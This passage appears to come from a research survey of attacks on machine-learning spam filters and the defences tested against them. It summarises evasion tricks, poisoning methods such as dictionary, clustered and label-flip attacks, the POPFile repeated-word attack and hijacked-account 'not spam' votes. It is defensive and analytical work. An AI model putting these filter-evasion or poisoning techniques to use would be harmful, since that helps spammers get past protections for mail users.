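They tested the feature selection method with a linear support vector machine on the TREC 2007 corpus, using 2,500 messages for training and another 2,500 for testing. They first cut the vocabulary from over 20,000 words to 500 with a standard method, then applied their own to those 500. They chose λ so that the filter would lose at most 1% of its ordinary detection rate when blocking 1% of legitimate mail. Two simulated attackers could each change up to 20 words per message. One knew the filter exactly, and the other trained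 a surrogate on 500 emails.

Without an attack, the new selection method did about as well as the traditional one, with no statistically significant difference. Under attack it caught significantly more spam for every list length Zhang and colleagues show, against both attackers. The attacks were adaptive, since each one targeted the classifier built on the new word list. The defence only forced attackers to change a few more words, and 20 changes were still enough to evade the filter almost every time. This was true even for the attacker with only a surrogate classifier, though that attacker knew which words were on the list. A matching test on PDF malware, with a nonlinear support vector machine, gave similar but noisier results.

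Selecting 100 words out of 500 means evaluating 45,050 candidate lists, and the method trains and attacks several classifiers for each. Zhang and colleagues consider the computing time tolerable because the selection happens only when somebody builds the filter. The computing time is also why they began with a conventional cut to 500 words, which removed over 97% of the vocabulary without taking attackers into account.

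### When attackers swap one word for another

Li and Vorobeychik point out that removing words from a filter's vocabulary can make evasion easier. If the filter has dropped "affordable", a spammer can write it in place of "cheap" and lower the message's spam score by 2.48 points with little change in meaning. They call this feature cross-substitution. Their model groups equivalent words into classes, such as "money" and "cash" or "clearance" and "claerance", and counts a swap within a class as zero changes. Models that count such a swap as two changes underestimate how often a spammer can evade the filter.

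Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, linear and nonlinear support vector machines, and a neural network on word lists of different lengths. The data were email from the Enron and Ling-Spam collections and a set of internet advertisements. For Enron, the lists had between 5 and 1,000 words, chosen from 3,000 candidates. A simulated spammer then modified the test spam. Without an attack, the error rate was lowest at a moderate number of words, and adding more brought little benefit. The best number of words tended to be larger under attack. Letting the spammer swap words that differed in at most two letters raised the error rate further, and larger groups of interchangeable words increased it more. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors.

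Li and Vorobeychik tested two defences. The first merges each class of equivalent words into one feature, so that "money" and "cash" count as the same word and swapping them does not affect the classifier. The second, a kind of retraining in advance, is a game in which the designer moves first, as in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg model. A solver finds the weights that do best against a set of simulated spammers, and the spammers then attack those weights. The solver adds their new messages to the problem and repeats the process until the spammers find nothing new. To keep the problem manageable, the study grouped the spam into about 100 typical attackers.

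Merging often did much better than Brückner and Scheffer's method on Enron, but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even an ordinary support vector machine made few errors. Some loss is to be expected, since grouping words that differ by up to two letters can put "cheap" with "cheat" or "meeting" with "melting". The game did better than every alternative on all three collections. It also includes a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and on Ling-Spam it kept more words when the simulated spammer was allowed more queries.

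The simulated spammers attacked each defended classifier directly, so these tests count as adaptive, but the spammers had only 5 or 10 queries per message. The earlier search for a way to disguise "cheap mortgage" took six queries against a filter with four words, and Lowd and Meek's attackers used thousands. With a more realistic number of queries, a spammer might get past the merged classes too, for instance by using a synonym that nobody had listed.

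### Cleaning the text first

Text normalisation, a more common defence similar to merging variants, repairs disguised words before the filter splits the message into words. It can delete invisible characters, which recent spam campaigns have used, replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, join spaced-out letters, and correct misspellings. If it replaces 3 with "e" and 0 with "o", "ch3ap m0rtgage" becomes "cheap mortgage" again, and its score returns from zero to +4.79. The method requires no retraining and works with both naive Bayes and support vector machines.

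Correcting disguised spellings involves guesswork, since the digit 1 can stand for "l" or "i". A program that turns every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one will also corrupt real Russian mail, so it should probably act only on words that mix alphabets. Correction can also remove evidence of spam. Legitimate senders rarely write "m0rtgage", so once a filter has been trained on a few spam messages containing it, the word becomes a better sign of spam than "mortgage". A filter can avoid this loss by keeping both versions or by using the number of corrections as a feature.

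Jorgensen and colleagues did not try to undo disguised spellings in their experiments because, they argued, there are too many ways to disguise a word for most filters to handle efficiently. Their own program split text at every character that was not a letter or digit, so "vi@gra" became "vi" and "gra". They cite a 2005 program by Lee and Ng that restored disguised text with high accuracy. It uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the characters on the page as noisy signs of the letters the writer intended and looks for the most probable original. Jorgensen and colleagues did not run this program in front of their classifiers, so they did not measure how much it would help naive Bayes or a support vector machine, or how long it would keep working against a spammer who tests new disguises. Restoring spelling does not counter added good words or synonyms, which are already spelled correctly.

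A filter can also work on characters instead of words. Jorgensen and colleagues tested one by Bratko and Filipič that builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and labels a message according to which model compresses it better. A misspelling affects only a small part of the evidence, and earlier tests had found the filter quite robust to obfuscation, but it was still vulnerable to padding. With 500 good words added to half of the spam, it caught 70% of the spam when it read the first 5,000 bytes of each message and 63% when it read 10,000. The attack was much less effective at the default setting of 2,500 bytes, possibly because the filter stopped reading before it reached the padding, which was always at the end of the message.

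## Tests of defences against poisoning

Defences against evasion assume that the training mail is trustworthy, but a defence against poisoning has to find the planted messages, or limit the harm they do, without knowing which messages the attacker wrote. Researchers have tried discarding suspicious messages before training, adjusting the filter's thresholds afterwards, and changing the training method. As with evasion, the results depend heavily on whether the simulated attacker adapted to the defence.

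### Rejecting messages that do harm

The team behind the dictionary attack on SpamBayes also proposed a defence, which Nelson and colleagues call Reject On Negative Impact. It measures what each candidate message does to a small filter:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the training pool to train on, and another 50 to test on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
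3. Count how many extra mistakes the candidate causes on the 50 test messages.
4. Repeat with four new draws, average the results, and discard the candidate if the average harm is too large.

One dictionary email does visible harm here because the training set is tiny. With ten spam and ten ham messages, a word that occurs in five of the ham has a SpamBayes score of 0.08, and one dictionary email raises it to 0.20. The score of a word that occurs in only one ham message rises from 0.25 to 0.48, which is so close to neutral that SpamBayes ignores the word. In a training set of 10,000 messages, one dictionary email would barely change the score of a word that occurs in half the ham.

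Nelson and colleagues tested the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, running each version 15 times. The test set had 50 messages, about 25 of them ham. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. In this test, any cut-off between those two numbers catches every attack message and raises no false alarms.

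That result is encouraging but preliminary, as Nelson and colleagues say. They report success on the same messages in which they found the gap, and they did not check whether the method would also reject unusual ham. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Someone who split the dictionary across ten emails would do less harm with each, and an email that reduces the number of correctly classified ham messages by less than 4.4 looks like ordinary spam.

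The method failed completely against the focused attack, which blocks one expected email. The planted words affect only that future email, so they may do no measurable harm to a sample of past mail. Testing messages one at a time also misses harm that they do only in combination.

The method also requires clean test filters. If 1% of the pool is already poison, a random set of 20 messages contains at least one attack message 18% of the time, and a candidate message does less harm to a filter that is already damaged. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) therefore argue that the method suits an owner who adds new mail to a clean filter, but not one whose original training set contains the attack. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) add that testing every message scales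 poorly. Each test only updates some counts in naive Bayes, but a support vector machine has to be retrained.

### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If it raised them all equally, the ranking of messages would stay the same, and the owner could undo the damage by raising the thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tried this by training SpamBayes on half of the mail and scoring the other half. For any threshold t they calculated

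g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

which is the share of spam among the messages on the wrong side of t. If 10 spam messages fall below t and 190 ham messages fall above it, g is 0.05. They set the boundary between ham and unsure where g is 0.05 and the boundary between unsure and spam where g is 0.95, or alternatively at 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, no ham went to the spam folder at any strength of attack, and only a moderate amount was marked unsure. But almost all the spam was marked unsure too, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set, so users would still have to sort it themselves. The equal-shift assumption probably fails because planted dictionaries raise the scores of rare words far more than those of common ones. Some ham then scores higher than some spam, and changing the thresholds cannot restore the original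 order.

### Giving the attack its own component

Miller and colleagues attribute the weakness of naive Bayes to its use of a single set of word probabilities for all spam, because planted messages that look like ham get averaged into that set. Their defence models spam as a mixture of two components, each with its own word probabilities, in the hope that the planted messages will fall into one of them.

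The owner doesn't know which spam-labelled messages belong to which component, so the method estimates both together with the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

1. Seed component 1 with the word frequencies of all the spam-labelled mail, and component 2 with those of the ham.
2. For each spam-labelled message, calculate the probability that it came from each component.
3. Recompute the word frequencies of each component, counting each message in proportion to those probabilities.
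4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the four-word example, the attacker planted 50 messages reading "meeting attached" among 100 genuine spam messages. With multinomial probabilities, the first pass gives each planted message a 75% probability of belonging to component 2, compared with 4% for "cheap mortgage". The planted messages then count as about 12 in component 1 instead of 50, so component 1 looks more like genuine spam, and the next pass separates the planted messages from genuine spam further.

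Once the estimates converge, the method discards the component whose messages mostly fit the ham model better than the component's own model. It uses two components only if they fit the mail sufficiently better than one does, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. Under the criterion's usual form, with about 8,000 spam messages and 19,080 words, a second component must raise the log-likelihood by about 86,000, or about 11 per message.

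Miller and colleagues tested the defence on part of the TREC 2005 corpus, with 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages for training and 3,994 messages for testing. Each attack email was as long as a real spam message and contained words drawn at random from the ham model. A stronger attack used only the 8,645 words that are more common in ham than in spam. The tests used up to 100,000 attack emails.

When the attack arrived in a new batch of mail, ordinary naive Bayes lost accuracy rapidly beyond 20,000 attack emails, and sooner against the stronger version. The mixture's accuracy stayed around 90% throughout. It isolated the attack almost perfectly, placing at most one of the stronger attack's emails in the genuine spam component. The criterion selected two components at every attack strength above zero. When the attack was already in the original training set, the mixture did about as well as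 ordinary naive Bayes against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

These attacks use far more messages than the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Twenty thousand attack emails equal 125% of the clean training set, compared with about 1% for the dictionary attack. The two are closer in word count. Twenty thousand emails of ordinary length contain about 2.5 times as many words as all the clean spam, and 101 copies of the Usenet word list contain about 3.2 times as many as all the clean mail.

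The test suits the defence, since the attack emails come from the same ham frequencies that seed the second component. Miller and colleagues did not try a dictionary attack, a focused attack, or an attacker who mixes spam words into the planted messages. They acknowledge that poisoning both classes at once would be harder to handle, and that ordinary changes in spam over time might need their own component. The method might also discard spam padded with good words, because it resembles ham, and an owner needs those examples when retraining against good-word attacks.

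### Filters that look for outliers

A more general form of data sanitisation discards training messages that look unusual, whatever the classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues had already bounded the damage that can get past an idealised filter of this kind, fitted to clean data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested filters that the owner has to fit to the poisoned data. They used five, each set to discard the most unusual 5% of each class:

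- The L2 filter is the sphere rule that Steinhardt and colleagues used, based on distance from the class centre.
- The slab filter is the same as their slab rule.
- The loss filter trains a classifier on everything and looks for the messages it fits worst.
- The SVD filter, named after singular value decomposition, finds a few directions that capture most of the variation in the data and looks for messages that stray from them.
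- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from a message to its fifth-closest neighbour.

The attacker adds poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean set and knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored each attack by its result under the filter most effective against it, so a successful attack has to work against all five.

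#### Why clustered poison looks normal

An attacker can hide poisoned messages from outlier filters by planting many copies. If the attacker plants 60 copies of one strange message, each copy's fifth-closest neighbour is an identical copy at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter ranks them as the most normal messages in the collection. The copies also weaken the SVD filter, because a large cluster can determine one of the directions the filter treats as typical. They weaken the loss filter too, because fitting 60 identical messages reduces the training loss much more than fitting one.

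Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poisoned messages doesn't weaken the attack. Against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, copies of just two messages, one labelled spam and one labelled ham, can achieve any result that many different messages could.

Ten copies of a single message can have the same effect on a support vector machine as ten different planted spam messages. Training stops at the weights where the penalty on large weights balances the pull of the messages. A spam-labelled message x pulls the weights by x if its score is below +1, and has no pull if its score is above +1. Ten planted spam messages that score below +1 therefore have a combined pull equal to their sum. Ten copies of their average have the same pull, because the score is linear and so the average also scores below +1. For example, "meeting meeting" and "attached attached" together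 have the same effect as two copies of "meeting attached". If the original messages pass a filter whose permitted region is convex, their average passes too. The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex regions for each class, and the nearest-neighbour filter passes any large enough pile of copies.

The theorem treats the permitted region as fixed, although the filters shift slightly when the poison changes, and it may require a fractional number of copies. An owner could also delete duplicates, but the attacker can respond by adding a little random variation to each copy. Koh and colleagues had to do this anyway for text, because their calculated messages contained fractions of words. They rounded each fraction at random, so that 0.1 of a word became one word a tenth of the time.

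Rounding can push a message past the L2 filter's limit. A message with 0.1 of each of 1,000 words has a squared length of 10, but after rounding it has about 100 whole words and a squared length of about 100. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the expected distance after rounding. They also repeated each rounded message two or three times to keep the poisoned messages clustered.

#### Three attacks

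The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade with clusters, because 3% poison can't move a class centre very far. The attacker has to stay within their limits while searching for the most damaging pair of messages. Koh and colleagues devised three ways to search. Two of them start from *decoy weights*, which classify the test data badly but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker finds these weights by training on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test messages.

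| Attack | How it finds the poison | Enron error (%) | IMDB error (%) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changes the two messages step by step in the direction that most raises the test loss | 18.3 | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | Solves for the two messages that make training stop at the decoy weights | 22.5 | 27.8 | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | Keeps adding the permitted message with the highest loss, provided it fits the decoy weights | 23.7 | 29.2 | 28 minutes |

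With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the linear support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, whichever of the five filters the owner used.

The min-max attack is an improved version of the attack Steinhardt and colleagues used to compute their bounds. Without the decoy weights, the loss filter limited it to 10% error on Enron, because the classifier never learned to fit the poisoned messages, which made them easy to detect. With the decoy weights, the poisoned classifier fits these messages well. Older attacks that ignored the filters caused at most 10% error.

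The L2 filter is still essential because it keeps out extremely distant messages. The slab and loss filters each reduced the damage on Enron by a few percentage points, while the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters did not help. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, the influence attack had no appreciable effect.

The attacks depend on the attacker knowing how the owner trains the classifier. When Koh and colleagues trained it with logistic regression, or with a single quick pass over the data instead of an exact solution, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage from all three attacks, but the other four filters did not. An attacker can prepare for this by choosing poison that fits the decoy weights by a wider margin. A person reading the planted bags of words might also notice something wrong, although Koh and colleagues consider collections too large for anyone to read.

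They argue that a perfect model of ordinary data would not solve the problem, because even poison that looks entirely realistic can skew averages. They find it more promising to change the loss. Suppose poison makes up 3% of the full training set and a classifier could minimise the number of training errors directly. For every 100 messages, the poison can add at most 3 errors to the total of the best clean classifier, so the chosen classifier makes at most 3 more errors than that one on the 97 clean messages, or 3.1%. The hinge loss gives no such guarantee because it has no upper limit. But minimising errors directly is computationally hard, and if training uses a bounded loss that approximates the error count, an attacker could try to trap it in a poor solution.

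#### Milder results

Outlier removal has done better in other tests. *Sever* (2018) presents a method that trains a classifier, removes the messages that pull the weights unusually strongly in a shared direction, and trains again. On Enron spam with 1% poison, its error was 7.3%, against 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler outlier filters and 3% without poison. The method is provably robust when the data are not too heavy-tailed, a condition that word counts may not meet. Koh and colleagues considered it promising but wanted to see it tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

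Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied classifiers that update after every example, and fitted the filters to clean data that the attacker could not alter. The slab filter did best. In their analysis, it could make the attacker's goal impossible while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. IMDB was the hardest of their four datasets to protect, and when the filters were weak, the attacker caused more errors there than there were poisoned examples. They used logistic regression on reviews condensed to 100 numbers each, which leaves an attacker much less room to manipulate the data than a bag-of-words representation with 89,527 words. The slab filter's success therefore doesn't contradict its poor results against Koh and colleagues' attacks.

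### Does regularisation help?

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how much any one message can change the weights. They designed their Enron attacks against a classifier with a penalty of strength 0.09, then varied the classifier's actual penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. (A larger penalty corresponds to a smaller C.) With the L2 filter in place, the error generally rose as the penalty grew. At 0.009, the influence attack produced less than 10% error, though the min-max attack still produced 22%.

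They explain that a classifier with small weights can't fit both the clean messages and the poison, so it fits the clean ones worse. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter detect the poison, but overall they suggest that defenders might want to regularise less than they otherwise would.

A group at Imperial College London reached a more favourable conclusion about regularisation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and Spencer (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, object that earlier attacks hold the strength of the penalty constant, whereas an owner would normally choose it from the data, so the poison affects the choice. When they modelled this, the penalty made the classifier more stable, and the best strength increased with the share of poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning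 Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, applied the analysis to logistic regression and concluded that holding the penalty fixed makes classifiers look more fragile than they are. The follow-up, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), found that regularisation significantly reduced the damage when the owner set its strength with a small trusted sample, and did not harm performance when there was no attack.

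The two groups ran different experiments. Koh and colleagues varied the penalty while holding the poison fixed, with an outlier filter already ruling out extreme messages. The Imperial group adjusted the penalty in response to the attack and left combining it with data sanitisation for later. A penalty probably helps most against planted messages that are far from ordinary mail, which an outlier filter removes anyway. Both experiments support choosing the penalty's strength on mail that the attacker can't have touched. On Enron, the owner would then have chosen a weak penalty against the influence attack, and no setting would have helped much against the min-max attack.

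### Repairing flipped labels

Attackers who can only flip labels are weaker. Koh and colleagues tried a published label-flip attack on Enron in which the attacker could even add mislabelled copies of the test messages. With 3% poison and only the L2 filter, it raised the error by about 2 percentage points. Larger numbers of flips can do more damage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes a 2011 study by Biggio and colleagues in which well-chosen flips damaged even support vector machines trained to resist them.

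The training method in that study adjusts the support vector machine for an expected rate of label errors. For each pair of messages, training uses the product of their two labels and their similarity. If every label has an independent chance μ of being wrong, the expected product of two labels is (1 − 2μ)² times its recorded value. With μ = 10%, the method multiplies the influence of every pair of different messages by 0.64 and leaves each message's product with itself unchanged. This spreads the coefficients over more messages. But the correction assumes that labels are flipped independently at random, and an attacker doesn't flip them that way.

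Paudice and colleagues relabel suspicious messages instead. For each training message, their method finds the k most similar messages, and if a large enough share of them have the same label, it gives the message that label. The method relies on the fact that damaging label flips tend to be far from the decision boundary, where a ham message labelled spam is surrounded by other ham.

The attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss flipped training labels one at a time, always choosing the flip that did the most harm. On SpamBase, flipping 20% of the labels made the average error 4.5 times as large. The defence, which relabels training examples, brought the error close to its level on clean data. When there was no attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse, presumably because it also changed some correct labels.

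Each run used only 100 training messages. The method required at least half of a message's neighbours to share a label before it relabelled the message. With two classes, some label always has at least half, so the method gave every message the majority label of its neighbours. The owner also used 100 trusted messages to choose k, and could have trained on those instead, since there were as many of them as untrusted ones.

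#### Training against flips

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, train a support vector machine with a kernel while a simulated attacker keeps flipping labels. Their method, FLORAL, repeats these steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their coefficients α, which measure how much each one shapes the boundary.
2. Take the examples at the top of the ranking and flip the labels of a random few.
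3. Adjust all the coefficients slightly to reduce the training loss on the altered labels.
4. Bring the coefficients back within their limits, between 0 and C, and balance them between the two classes.

Bal and colleagues do not let the attacker simply maximise the hinge loss, because it would then flip the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary, which are also the easiest flips to recognise. They proved that the procedure converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

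FLORAL was tested on IMDB reviews in which the labels that most influenced RoBERTa, a neural network, had been flipped. The support vector machines took each review as a list of 768 numbers that RoBERTa had computed from the text, rather than as a bag of words. The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly at the end of training.

| Training labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Relabelling by neighbours | RoBERTa |
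|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 77.2 |

FLORAL did far better than RoBERTa under heavy poisoning, but most of that advantage came from using a support vector machine, since an ordinary one trailed FLORAL by at most about half a point. FLORAL's lead over the ordinary machine was larger on an artificial dataset with two features, where it scored 76.8% against 71.7% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Relabelling by neighbours performed very badly when 40% of the labels were flipped, probably because so many of the neighbours had false labels. Bal and colleagues had set the relabelling threshold to match the true share of flipped labels, which an owner wouldn't know.

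The results provide little evidence about word-count classifiers, since RoBERTa's embeddings already place reviews with similar opinions close together. Bal and colleagues also warn that FLORAL may work less well against types of attack they did not test.

### What the owner has to know already

Each defence needs something that the poisoned data alone can't supply.

| Defence | What the owner needs | Main weakness in tests |
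|---|---|---|
| Reject On Negative Impact | A mostly clean pool of labelled mail | Missed focused attacks |
| Moving thresholds | Labelled mail to hold back for scoring | Marked almost all spam unsure |
| Naive Bayes mixture | Clean ham, with poison only in the spam | No gain against weak attacks already in the original training set |
| Outlier filters | A rough idea of how much to discard | Clustered poison passed all five |
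| Tuned regularisation | A small trusted sample | Conflicting results |
| Relabelling by neighbours | A trusted sample to choose k | Collapsed with 40% of labels flipped |
| FLORAL | A guess at how many labels to flip in training | Barely beat an ordinary support vector machine on reviews |

Koh and colleagues note that effective defences in earlier work usually relied on extra information, most often a trusted sample. Such a sample can be expensive or impossible to collect, and an owner with a large one doesn't need the rest of the data. They consider it an open question whether a small one is enough to stop an attacker without also rejecting unusual but genuine messages. Defences can also use the time each message arrived. Cretu and colleagues, who introduced the term data sanitisation in this field, reasoned in 2008 that an attack would show up only in short stretches of a long training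 period, but a patient attacker could spread the planted messages out.

A trusted sample must also be free of attack emails, and checking labels by hand does not guarantee that. Dictionary and focused attack emails really are spam, so a careful person would confirm their labels and include them. That person might exclude a 90,000-word email because it looks odd, but would not exclude a short advertisement that mentions a rival company's name and products.

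## Observations of filters in use

The spammers in the experiments were programs that researchers wrote. Evidence about real spammers comes from collections of their mail and from filter makers' accounts of attacks on their products. It is good evidence of which tricks spammers try, but much weaker evidence of how often the tricks work.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

In the early 2000s, "Bayesian poisoning" meant any attempt to defeat a naive Bayes filter by adding innocent words to spam, whether by evasion or by poisoning. Vendors disagreed about whether either worked. Postini claimed that both did, and Cloudmark's chief scientist, Ved Prakash, said that spammers' programs would keep adding legitimate words until a Bayesian filter let the message through. Process Software replied that such tricks had little success, if any. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay had popularised Bayesian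 filtering, argued that spammers can't guess the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, because they are different for each recipient.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, pointed out that these opinions matched the kind of filter each party had. Postini and Cloudmark sold non-Bayesian filters, while Process Software and Graham had Bayesian ones. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, since he worked on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, but he reviewed the published tests instead of relying on anyone's claims.

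In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, the creator of POPFile, added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through only 0.04% of the versions. He then sent 10,000 versions to a single user, each with a "web bug", a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message. By training a second filter on the versions that got through, he found a small set of words that reliably disguised the spam. The attack fails if the user's mail program doesn't load remote images.

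Wittel and Wu got padded spam past SpamBayes, but critics objected that their messages had very few headers, which most Bayesian filters use as evidence. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) also objected that they seemed to have trained the filter on every message, which he thought was a poor method.

The largest effect in the review came from *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004). Stern and colleagues used the Ling-Spam collection (2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages) and added 102 random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to every spam message, in both the training and the test mail. The naive Bayes filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. The precision of a version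 that used only the most informative words fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

In message counts, the first filter blocked about 235 legitimate emails instead of 87, and the second about 88 instead of 28. Both filters also caught slightly more spam, because the added words had come to indicate spam. A spammer who joined this attack would therefore get less mail delivered. Stern and colleagues compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, because the attack needs all the biggest spammers to cooperate, but any who drop out get more of their own mail through. They added that filters with a long history of clean mail would change only slowly, and they did not consider the attack an immediate danger. In September 2004 a slide from SpamAssassin (2004) described it as "an attack that does work", but the slide cites the same laboratory report, which Mason, SpamAssassin's creator, had co-written, so it is not separate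 evidence from the field.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, flooding the filter with spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. Each message adds to the total amount of spam, which lowers the estimated frequency of every genuine spam word. He ran 3,417 real spam messages and 6,658 legitimate ones through a filter that trained itself on its own classifications. Its catch rate fell from 99.8% to about 97%, but only after he had added 341,700 one-word messages, or roughly 3,400 for each extra spam delivered.

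He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". That was a fair reading of the tests, though none of them involved a real spammer. His main defence, cutting off the spammer's feedback, suits a filter on someone's own computer better than a web mail service, where a spammer can open an account and watch what arrives. Two years later, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes also undercut the judgement "impractical", because it needed control of only 1% of the training messages and no feedback.

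### One word, a thousand times

A weakness in POPFile appeared a few months after the review. POPFile scores every word in a message and, like the multinomial version of naive Bayes, counts every repeat. A spammer can therefore outweigh the rest of the message by repeating a word that is only slightly more common in ham than in spam enough times.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a real pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had classified as spam with odds of about 5,800 to 1 and added the word "one" to it 1,000 times. In the user's mail "one" was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.464 for spam and 0.536 for ham, so each copy divided the odds of spam by 1.153. The thousand copies divided them by about 10⁶², and POPFile classified the message as ham with near certainty. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough to make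 ham the more likely class.

Repeating a word that leans even slightly towards ham makes it strong evidence, so the spammer here doesn't need to guess the recipient's own words, which Graham argued spammers can't do. In the word counts of several long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words that the filter scored leaned towards ham. Guillion and Graham-Cumming inferred from these scores, without counting delivered messages, that a randomly chosen common word would get spam through 50% to 80% of the time, compared with less than 1% for ordinary spam.

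Correcting the mistake creates a second problem, because the filter then adds 1,000 occurrences of "one" to its spam counts. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and then reclassified them as spam. POPFile then blocked a friendly note containing all three words, which it had previously classified as legitimate with high confidence. They had chosen the words to match the note, but a spammer who sent one user hundreds of messages could include them by chance.

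SpamBayes is immune because it ignores repeats of a word. For POPFile, Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested limiting how many times a word can count in one message, or ignoring common and nearly neutral words. If POPFile counted "one" only once, the word would lower the advertisement's log-odds of 8.67 by 0.14. The spammer would then need 61 different words of that strength, as in an ordinary good-word attack. Guillion and Graham-Cumming did not report any spammer repeating words this way.

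### What spammers were sending

Collections of real spam from the same years show that spammers were trying to hide words and add innocent ones. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected at decoy addresses between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some kind of trick. A popular one was "invisible ink", white text on a white background, which added innocent words that readers would not see. Another was to split "Viagra" with HTML comments, which a mail program doesn't display.

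However, the share of spam with no tricks was rising, and Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their mail easier to spot. Graham went further in *So Far, So Good*, saying that hiding incriminating words had so far been "a complete failure" because spellings such as "V1agra" gave a filter better evidence than the original word. He based this on his own mail, and a filter benefits only after it has learned the new spelling.

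According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind SpamAssassin, a Microsoft researcher compared spam that Hotmail volunteers had sorted by hand in 2003 and 2004. The average number of tricks per spam rose from 1.33 to 1.73, and by 2004 up to 20% of spam disguised its words. Both trends can be true if the spammers who still used tricks used more of them. The samples also differ, since decoy addresses collect whatever spammers send to harvested addresses, while the volunteers sorted mail that reached real users.

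In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) looked for signs that spammers respond to filters. They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin, using only its handwritten content rules. Rules tended to match the most spam around the time of their release and less afterwards. For example, of the six releases, the one from January 2007 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

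Developers write rules to fit the spam they have already seen, so the rules would become somewhat less effective on later spam even if spammers ignored SpamAssassin. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline of HTML tricks to better detection, but the decline began in late 2003, before SpamAssassin added its rules against the tricks in June 2004. Other filters may have been responsible. Some tricks, including illegal characters in subject lines, became more common after SpamAssassin could detect them. The study left out SpamAssassin's Bayesian test, which users can retrain between releases, so it doesn't show how quickly spammers would make a learning filter less effective.

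### False votes at web mail services

The best evidence of real poisoning comes from web mail services, whose users help label the mail. Huang and colleagues judged it unrealistic for an attacker to get spam labelled as ham, except on these services. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. Their detection method identified 1.1 million accounts as probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The false votes mainly let the spammers' sending addresses stay in use for longer. The study confirms that spammers corrupt labels on a large scale but doesn't measure the effect on word weights.

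*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes the same tactic at Gmail. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the classifier's boundary. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the Berkeley group's scheme, these are causative integrity attacks. Neither account mentions spammers trying to get legitimate email blocked, which is the aim of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

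Bursztein did not say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any attempt changed Gmail's verdicts. He recommended limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same mail, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of curated examples before launch. The curated examples are a trusted sample, which many defences against poisoning also need.

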